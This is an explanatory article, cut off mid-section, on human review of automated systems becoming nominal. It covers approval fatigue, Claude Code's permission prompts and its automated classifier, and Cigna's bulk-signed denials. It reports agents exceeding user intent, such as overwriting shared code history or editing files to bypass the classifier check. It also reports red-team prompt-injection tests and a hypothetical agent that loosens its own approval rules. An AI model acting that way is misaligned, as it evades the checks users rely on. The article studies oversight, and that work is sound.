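# Human-in-the-loop oversight failures and self-updating AI systems without a review checkpoint

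## What human review is meant to do, and how it becomes nominal

Human oversight of an automated system means that at least one person supervises it and has some power over what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk uses. Companies that sell AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages) design them to stop at certain points and ask the user for permission. The reasoning is that testing before release will not find all of a system's mistakes, and a person who looks at the output can stop the ones that matter.

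Human reviewers often look at a system's decisions without stopping any of them. Review is nominal when an organisation records it as done although it had little chance of changing the outcome. For example, a caseworker who clears a queue of machine recommendations by clicking "approve" leaves a complete audit trail but does not make the people affected any safer. A related problem arises when an AI system can change itself while people are using it, because a reviewer who approves its actions one at a time may never see a change that affects all of them.

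### Before, during and after the act

People use "human in the loop" loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data for a system. They trace it to aviation, where the human prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the human's responses become training data. In the stricter sense, a person must approve, correct or reject the output before it takes effect. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives an ordinary example. An AI system reads a student's message to the support office, assigns a category and a priority, and drafts a reply. A member of staff then sees a summary and chooses to approve, edit or refer it.

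When a human is on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can step in. For example, a driver might let the car steer itself down a motorway with their hands near the wheel.

After-the-fact review starts once an automated action has taken effect. For example, a platform's software takes down a post, the user complains, and an employee decides whether to put it back. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025), Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, brings qualified staff into content moderation only at this stage.

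Companies mix three levels of human oversight. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, publishes design guidance for people who build agents. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into those that run alone, those that run while an operator is notified, and those that wait for approval. Only requiring approval can prevent a harm outright. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of software that selects people for arrest and search, where an officer who later releases the wrong suspect acts too late to prevent the arrest.

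### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person in one of these positions reduces risk only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, meaning an available action that would make a difference. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise the risk and know what would avert it. They need self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention and to follow through on a choice. They also need fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. In an ordinary workplace, meeting these conditions requires information, time, competence, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing.

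Reviewers are limited by the information they receive. The staff member at the university sees a summary, and if it leaves out the one sentence in which the student mentions a crisis, reading the summary carefully won't reveal it. More explanation does not always help. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written vignettes. They chose less accurately when a wrong machine recommendation came with a simple, easily read explanation.

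Reviewers may also have too little time. Social media moderators, often working for subcontractors, have seconds to judge an item that software has flagged. The provider of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that suggested cancer treatments, relied on oncologists to catch its errors, but many of them lacked the time or the tools to challenge it, according to the EDPS. Sterz and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the override option stays on screen for only a split second, so the reviewer can't think or intervene in time.

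A competent reviewer needs to understand both the subject and the machine. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a scoring tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores, and in some cases they followed the scores uncritically.

Authority can be missing altogether. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm applied. (Its members were advising on a method, which is some distance from reviewing individual grades, though the defect is the same.)

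Probably more often, reviewers have formal authority to reject an output, but using it brings them trouble or extra work. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Client advisors could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so because they feared scrutiny from above. The deterrent can be much smaller than a manager's displeasure. The University of Kent piece gives the hypothetical example of a screen where approval takes one click and rejection takes several steps or a written justification. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let an output stand when they doubt they could explain their refusal well.

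Incentives also shape what reviewers want. The EDPS reports that targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices, rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and that many employees processed notices without proper review. The EDPS also cites field experiments on hiring and lending that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow the recommendations of a system designed to be fair than those of an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

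The accident-style cases are short summaries, each chosen to illustrate a point, and they rarely isolate a single cause. The Polish advisors, for example, also had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on overriding, so giving them permission might have changed very little on its own.

### Approval rate and catch rate

An organisation can check whether its review has become nominal by measuring the catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong items that the reviewer stops. The approval rate, the share of all requests that the reviewer approves, is easier to obtain but can be almost unrelated to the catch rate.

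Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, so 100 in all. Four reviewers might produce these results:

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Careful but jumpy | 90 | 999 | 98.9% | 90% |
| Refuses 100 actions at random | 0.1 on average | 99.9 on average | 99.9% | 0.1% |
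| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless actions refused by mistake, then

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

When *p* is tiny, the catch rate hardly affects the total. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, raising the catch rate from 0% to 100% changes the total by only 0.1 percentage points.

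An approval rate becomes informative once someone knows the error rate, which is the share of requests that are wrong. The share of errors that reviewers catch can't exceed the share of requests they refuse divided by the error rate. If one insurance decision in ten is wrong and reviewers approve 99.9% of them, they catch at most 1% of the errors, even if every refusal is correct. That approval rate shows that review is failing here, but it could be fine where errors are rare, so anyone reading such a figure for a coding agent needs the error rate too.

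Directly measuring the share of errors a reviewer catches requires items with known answers. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices them.

### Why attention gives out

A reviewer can start with everything on the list above and still end up approving without looking.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine requests. An agent's user sees many prompts, nearly all of them harmless, and approving them lets the work continue. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this user wants the task finished and is also supposed to be its safety check.

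Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It produces errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found it in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This is discouraging for the many guidelines that prescribe training, but training can still help. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which people who encountered system errors during training became better at spotting them later.

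Vigilance falls when too little happens, the opposite of what causes fatigue. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on laboratory studies from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this because, as she observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

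Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. An expert plant operator may become an inexperienced one after years of monitoring. Knowledge fades along with manual skill, because people recall less easily what they seldom use. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen to people who supervise AI agents, and they cite developers who feel distant from the code they must review. Some of their evidence is self-reported, and they call the brain-imaging evidence initial.

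### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, put the last two problems into an argument about how automation affects the operators who remain. The argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

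Taking over when the automation fails requires more skill than normal running does, but the operator is out of practice because the automation usually does the work. The operator also needs a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get this, whereas someone who must act at once works from minimal information.

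Monitoring an automated system is just as hard. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear basis for judging. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

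Bainbridge's five-page paper is about process industries such as chemical plants, and it draws on earlier studies rather than reporting a new experiment. Its concern that operators must take control within seconds mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, because an approval prompt waits for an answer. Judging whether a decision is acceptable is still a problem, though. Bainbridge held that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed they can follow. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. However, Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did identify automated errors, and they describe the research overall as mixed.

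### Blame without control

A reviewer who cannot do the job can still take the blame when the system fails, whether or not anyone intended this. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs responsibility for a failure over which they had limited control, protecting the technological system at their own expense.

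At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No indicator in the control room directly showed the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers reported human error and mentioned the control room's design later in their stories, if at all.

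Elish reads the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona the same way. A Volvo that Uber was testing was driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car, did not operate while that software was in control. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was likely not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone. The investigators also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to detect and prevent such distraction, which designers should expect, given Bainbridge's work.

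The pattern has exceptions. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because months of inquiry had assigned fault before the public heard of the accidents. She examines only a few cases and considers public perceptions of blame, mostly American, rather than legal liability. Her cases also involve people on the loop. A reviewer in the loop is plausibly more exposed to blame, because the approval log records their name.

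Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. These are also three of the four conditions for effective oversight, so a reviewer who lacks any one of them cannot protect anyone and cannot fairly be blamed for the outcome.

### When the system itself changes

All of this assumes that the system a reviewer checks on Friday is the one they learned to check on Monday. A self-updating system changes its own behaviour while in use, and it can do so through four things:

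- **Weights**, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Further training on users' reactions moves them.
- **Memory**, the notes and records that the system stores and reads back in later sessions.
- **Tools**, the programs and outside services it can call. Some agents can write new ones.
- **Workflow**, the sequence of steps and the prompts that govern them, including any rule about when to ask a person.

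Approving individual actions does not cover changes an agent makes to its own rules. For example, an agent might handle refunds, with a person approving every refund above £100. After a run of quick approvals, the agent stores a note that regular customers need no receipt. Writing the note moves no money, so it triggers no approval request. The next day's refunds look like the previous day's, and the reviewer, who judges each one separately, cannot see the mistaken rule behind them. If the agent had instead raised the approval threshold to £500, refunds between £100 and £500 would not have reached a reviewer.

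The approval rate will not reveal the change either. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions and never refuses a harmless one, and an update raises the share of dangerous actions from 1 to 3 in 1,000. The approval rate falls only from 99.91% to 99.73%, but the number of dangerous actions approved out of every 100,000 reviewed rises from 10 to 30.

Reviewers' knowledge also goes out of date. Under the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), organisations should reassess their oversight procedures whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' earlier training obsolete.

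Mitchell and colleagues suggest that nominal review and self-updating could reinforce each other, though they have not measured this in a deployed system. Suppose developers treat user approvals as a sign of success and train on them. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads fluently, so training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next round of review even weaker.

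Such cases lack a checkpoint that blocks the change itself until someone has reviewed it. An approval prompt is a checkpoint for only one action.

### The anti-patterns in Amazon's guidance

In engineering, an anti-pattern is a design choice that looks reasonable but reliably produces a bad result. AWS's guidance lists several anti-patterns, and three of them match the failures described so far.

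AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against "Routing all agent actions through human review regardless of risk level", which it says creates reviewer fatigue and rubber-stamp approvals. A cautious manager may start with this approach because checking everything sounds safer. The page also warns against "Providing reviewers with insufficient context", where review becomes a formality because reviewers see the proposed action without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the action's likely consequences.

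The remaining one concerns updates. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* describes it as "Applying automated behavioral changes at runtime without offline validation", which means changing the agent while it is serving users, without testing the change first. An agent that adjusts itself this way learns from feedback sooner, but the feedback is noisy and can make its behaviour worse.

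AWS gives no data for any of the three, and it sells the services it recommends as remedies. Its risk ratings are also hard to follow. It rates the risk of neglecting human approval of critical decisions as "High" and the risk of neglecting validated updates as "Medium", although it says a bad automatic update reaches every agent in production.

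## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the project's files and runs shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. A shell command can run a harmless test, but it can also delete a folder or send a password to someone else's server, so Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before every file write and shell command.

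Anthropic has since counted how users answered these prompts, tested whether users would notice a dangerous command, and made an automated check the default instead of human approval.

### How users avoided the prompts

*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's post launching the automated check, acknowledged that under the original default, users could not start a large task and walk away because the agent would keep stopping to ask for permission. Users found several ways around the prompts.

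The mildest way to reduce prompts is an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that approves one kind of command in advance. A rule that lets the agent run the project's tests gives it very little extra freedom. But many users wrote rules that approve any command starting with "python" or "node", which are programs that run scripts. A script can do almost anything the user can do, so such a rule approves nearly every possible command. Users could also click "don't ask again" on a prompt. The most drastic option was the setting `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off almost all prompts and checks.

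A safer alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can't reach anything valuable. However, users must configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do, and giving the agent network access breaks the isolation.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports how common workarounds for permission prompts had become. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 5% had rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allow running scripts, though Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. About 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and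 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

So a quarter of sessions had almost no review that could turn into a formality. In many others, the user had removed the checkpoint for a whole class of future commands, perhaps to get rid of one annoying prompt. Nobody reviewed that decision, and it still applied in later sessions where the same command might be dangerous.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such decisions and then surveyed 115. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person who has approved something ten times may just be tired of being asked.

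### What the approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%. Anthropic does not explain the rise, and the two groups of users may differ, since Claude Code was gaining users quickly. The rise is still a little surprising because allow-rules remove the most routine prompts, so the remaining ones should on average deserve more thought.

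Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The figure alone can't show this, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them.

Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans, which Claude Code can write before it starts work and submit for the user's approval. Users reject 39% of these plans, against 3% of individual permission requests. The same product can therefore get people to push back, but rejecting a plan is also easier to justify. The option to reject reads "No, keep planning", and the user can then say what to change, so a rejection leads to a better plan, whereas refusing a command mostly holds up the work. Developers can also use their professional expertise to judge a plan, while a single command arrives in the middle of a task and often makes little sense without the steps around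 it.

An independent survey supports the idea that developers treat code and commands differently. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use various coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Code review can miss the harm from such actions, because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

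Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. The reason can't be determined from the survey, but perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn posts, referrals and a paid survey site, so the sample does not represent developers in general. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks, a few self-declared bots and 251 responses completed implausibly fast. The developers described their own habits, which nobody observed.

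### The planted command

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly by planting a known error, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for what they understood to be a coding study.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

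Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through its classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Those counts are enough to rebuild the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
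|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

One way to compensate for an imperfect classifier is to have a person review every command too, so that a command runs only if both allow it. In this experiment, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

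The gain is small partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 that it let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 (13.6%). The commands that got past the classifier, which are the ones where a second check is useful, were apparently harder for people too.

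A human reviewer could still add a lot. One who caught 90% of what the classifier missed would raise the joint rate to about 98.9%. The table describes people who had been clicking through prompts. Someone who sees few prompts and studies each one might do far better, but the experiment did not test this.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue. The 5% is not far above the 3% of prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse for any reason, although these are different people doing different work.

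### How much the experiment can bear

Anthropic designed and published the experiment, and it gains from the result because a coding agent that rarely stops is more useful and gets more use. The same announcement reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode (Anthropic's name for the automated check) submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic's interest in the result doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to want somebody else to repeat the experiment.

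The testers were not working on their own code. A developer is more likely to recognise the danger when a command targets a database they built, and also has something to lose, which suggests that the experiment understates how well people do at work. Other differences could make it overstate this. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the command was clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often harder to spot. These effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of what any particular team would catch.

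The decline over a session is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures of 17% and 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not report assigning testers at random to see the command early or late. Testers who reached a fiftieth prompt before the dangerous one may click quickly, or may have been doing a task that produces many dull prompts. Fatigue is still the most likely explanation, given decades of research on vigilance, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Randomizing the position of the planted command would have done so with little extra work.

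Anthropic also does not report what share of harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused 10% of all commands, a catch rate of 13.6% would show almost no ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. The classifier's false alarms matter too, since a program that blocked every command would score 100% on this test. In Anthropic's separate data from March, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents.

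At these rates, in the example of 100,000 actions of which 100 are dangerous, reviewers like the testers would let about 86 dangerous actions through. The classifier would let through about 11 and block about 400 harmless ones. The comparison assumes that both rates hold in ordinary work, and the classifier's rates come from different months and different data.

A large gap between people and the classifier probably remains despite all these objections, since the testers' catch rate would have to be more than six times too low to close it. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan that gives some outside support for the low human figure. In it, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some relied on review by a model, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies stopped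 less overreach than either alternative, which Salerno and colleagues call counter-intuitive. But people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up.

### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales, one for the severity of harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something easy to undo, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

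At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate in the manually approved sessions at every severity level it tested.

These sessions involved real work with real stakes, which the experiment lacked. However, auto mode was optional in those months, so the two groups of sessions may have differed from the start. People who switch on a new safety feature may be more careful or more experienced than people who leave the settings alone.

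Manual and auto mode sessions may also involve different work. Anthropic advises users to manually review actions that change production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode for this kind of work and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more situations where severe harm is possible, and will look worse in the comparison even if manual review works well.

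Studying only flagged sessions creates a further problem, because the percentages are shares of the sessions that the safety systems flagged. If those systems flag auto-mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm falls even though serious harm is just as common. Rates across all sessions would settle this, but Anthropic does not report them or the number of sessions it graded.

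One bias probably runs the other way and makes auto mode look worse. Agents in auto mode work longer without stopping, so they have more chances to do harm in each session. The result is therefore modest evidence for auto mode, or at least against the fear that removing the prompts would cause many more accidents. Only a trial that randomly assigned users to one mode or the other could measure the effect.

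### What the classifier misses

The classifier now does the job that the prompts were meant to do, so its own catch rate matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it decided, as of March, which actions to let through:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do commands that match the user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode ignores the broad rules, such as the ones for Python.
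2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers keep a history of these files and can review the changes later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. A fast first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second pass reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a plausible excuse from the agent could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier did worse when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions. By contrast, the usual advice is that human reviewers should see the agent's reasoning.

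Anthropic's hardest test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code, which the request did not cover. These cases probably resemble everyday accidents more closely than a planted command does, because the agent takes the dangerous step while trying to carry out the user's request.

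Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) tested auto mode independently in April and got a much worse result. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, or the acceptable amount of damage, was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers judged each one against a known correct answer. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped.

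Auto mode failed partly because many actions never reached the classifier. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which skip the check. When the usual delete command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the file that records what exists. On clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions it should have blocked. Among the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

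Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also had no human reviewers for comparison, and people might do badly on the same tasks. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, so the percentages may be out of date. But some edits still bypass it. Anthropic's current documentation says that edits in the working folder go ahead without review, apart from a list of protected locations. The original default included a checkpoint where a user had to approve those edits, although the user might well have approved them without looking.

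Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This result shows little about what auto mode added, because attacks on the same models with permissions bypassed and no extra safeguards succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

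In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an outside developer, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, using a program that steals data. Each step looks like normal work, and he doubts any version of auto mode could catch the attack. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

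### Watching instead of approving

In February, before it launched auto mode, Anthropic argued that experienced users were already moving from approving each action to another way of supervising agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

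Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions behind them. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by monitoring it and intervening when needed rather than approving each action.

This reading is reasonable, but interruptions are weak evidence of safety. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The second, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Other common reasons were that the user had got enough help, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed their mind about the task. These reasons suggest that users were watching whether the work was going well, but none of them is stopping a dangerous command. Someone watching may also be too late, since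 a command can delete a folder in less than a second.

Other factors could also explain the change. At the time, Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so some of the change may just be people finding the setting they already wanted. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. It adds that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way because developers can test code before releasing it.

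The study also looked at agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. In these agents, 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones, where a mistake would be harder to notice. The true figures are probably lower, because the model that classified the actions tended to overcount human involvement.

Anthropic concluded that rules requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The August experiment supports this, at least for people who see prompts all day. It does not show that watching the agent and interrupting it works any better, because nobody in the experiment was asked to supervise that way. Whether automated approval should replace human approval more widely is part of a broader dispute about how to design review.

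### The defaults now in force

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an option for business teams. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. Large organisations and customers who use Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon or Google still had to opt in.

According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode has since become the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, on every plan and provider, starting with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. According to an October update, it would also become the default in most of Anthropic's other Claude apps for individual and team subscribers.

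Claude Code still starts in manual mode for organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, and for runs with no person present. In those unattended runs, it blocks any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for approval in advance. Users can choose a different mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Users who have never set a preference get the new default, with a notice the first time.

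Users still see some prompts in auto mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode restarts once the user approves the prompted action. Users can also write rules that always force a prompt for certain commands. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people on its own. These prompts are rarer and more likely to concern something important, which ought to help the user judge them. But when a prompt appears after three blocks in a row, the agent has just got stuck, and the user may simply want it moving again. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for users in that position.

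In its August announcement, Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still advises users to check Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March, Anthropic went further and said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

The advice only helps if the user reviews each prompt carefully, and switching to manual mode doesn't ensure that. Kunsman seems to manage it by reserving manual review for the small share of his work where he already knows a mistake could be catastrophic. Someone who follows the same advice for a whole day of production changes will be in the same position as the testers, having to spot a dangerous prompt after fifty others.

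## Insurance denials and benefit fraud findings issued in bulk

When reviewers in health insurance and public benefits make mistakes, the harm falls on strangers, whereas a developer who clicks through permission prompts mostly puts their own project at risk. The American health insurer Cigna had doctors sign denials that software had prepared. Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud, in most cases with no staff involved, and later rechecked the findings.

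### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In a 2023 investigation of Cigna with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that a nurse typically screens the claim and a medical director (a doctor employed by the insurer) then decides. Former executives said that denying a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so for a cheap test, paying the bill cost Cigna less than denying it.

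Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined Cigna in 2010 to find savings, got round this problem with a list of procedures and the diagnoses that justify each one. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It works in four steps:

1. A doctor treats a patient and sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software compares the codes with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
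3. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for denial and passes it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signs a batch of denials electronically. The patient gets a letter, signed by the medical director, refusing payment because the treatment was not medically necessary.

Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials without opening the patient's file. One said submitting 50 took about ten seconds. Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx claims.

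In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can detect nerve damage from diabetes. Cigna added the test to the list after officials estimated, in an internal presentation that year, that doing so would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denied claim, less than an ordinary denial could cost to process, so on these figures the denials saved money only if doctors spent almost no time on them.

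### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

According to the internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that speed.

Some patients may have received a proper review despite the low average, but there can't have been many. At four minutes per file, the doctors could have read 1,500 claims in 100 hours, or 0.5% of the total, with no time left for the rest. ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured the time, and Cigna disputes the figure, but an average ten times higher would still be only 12 seconds per claim.

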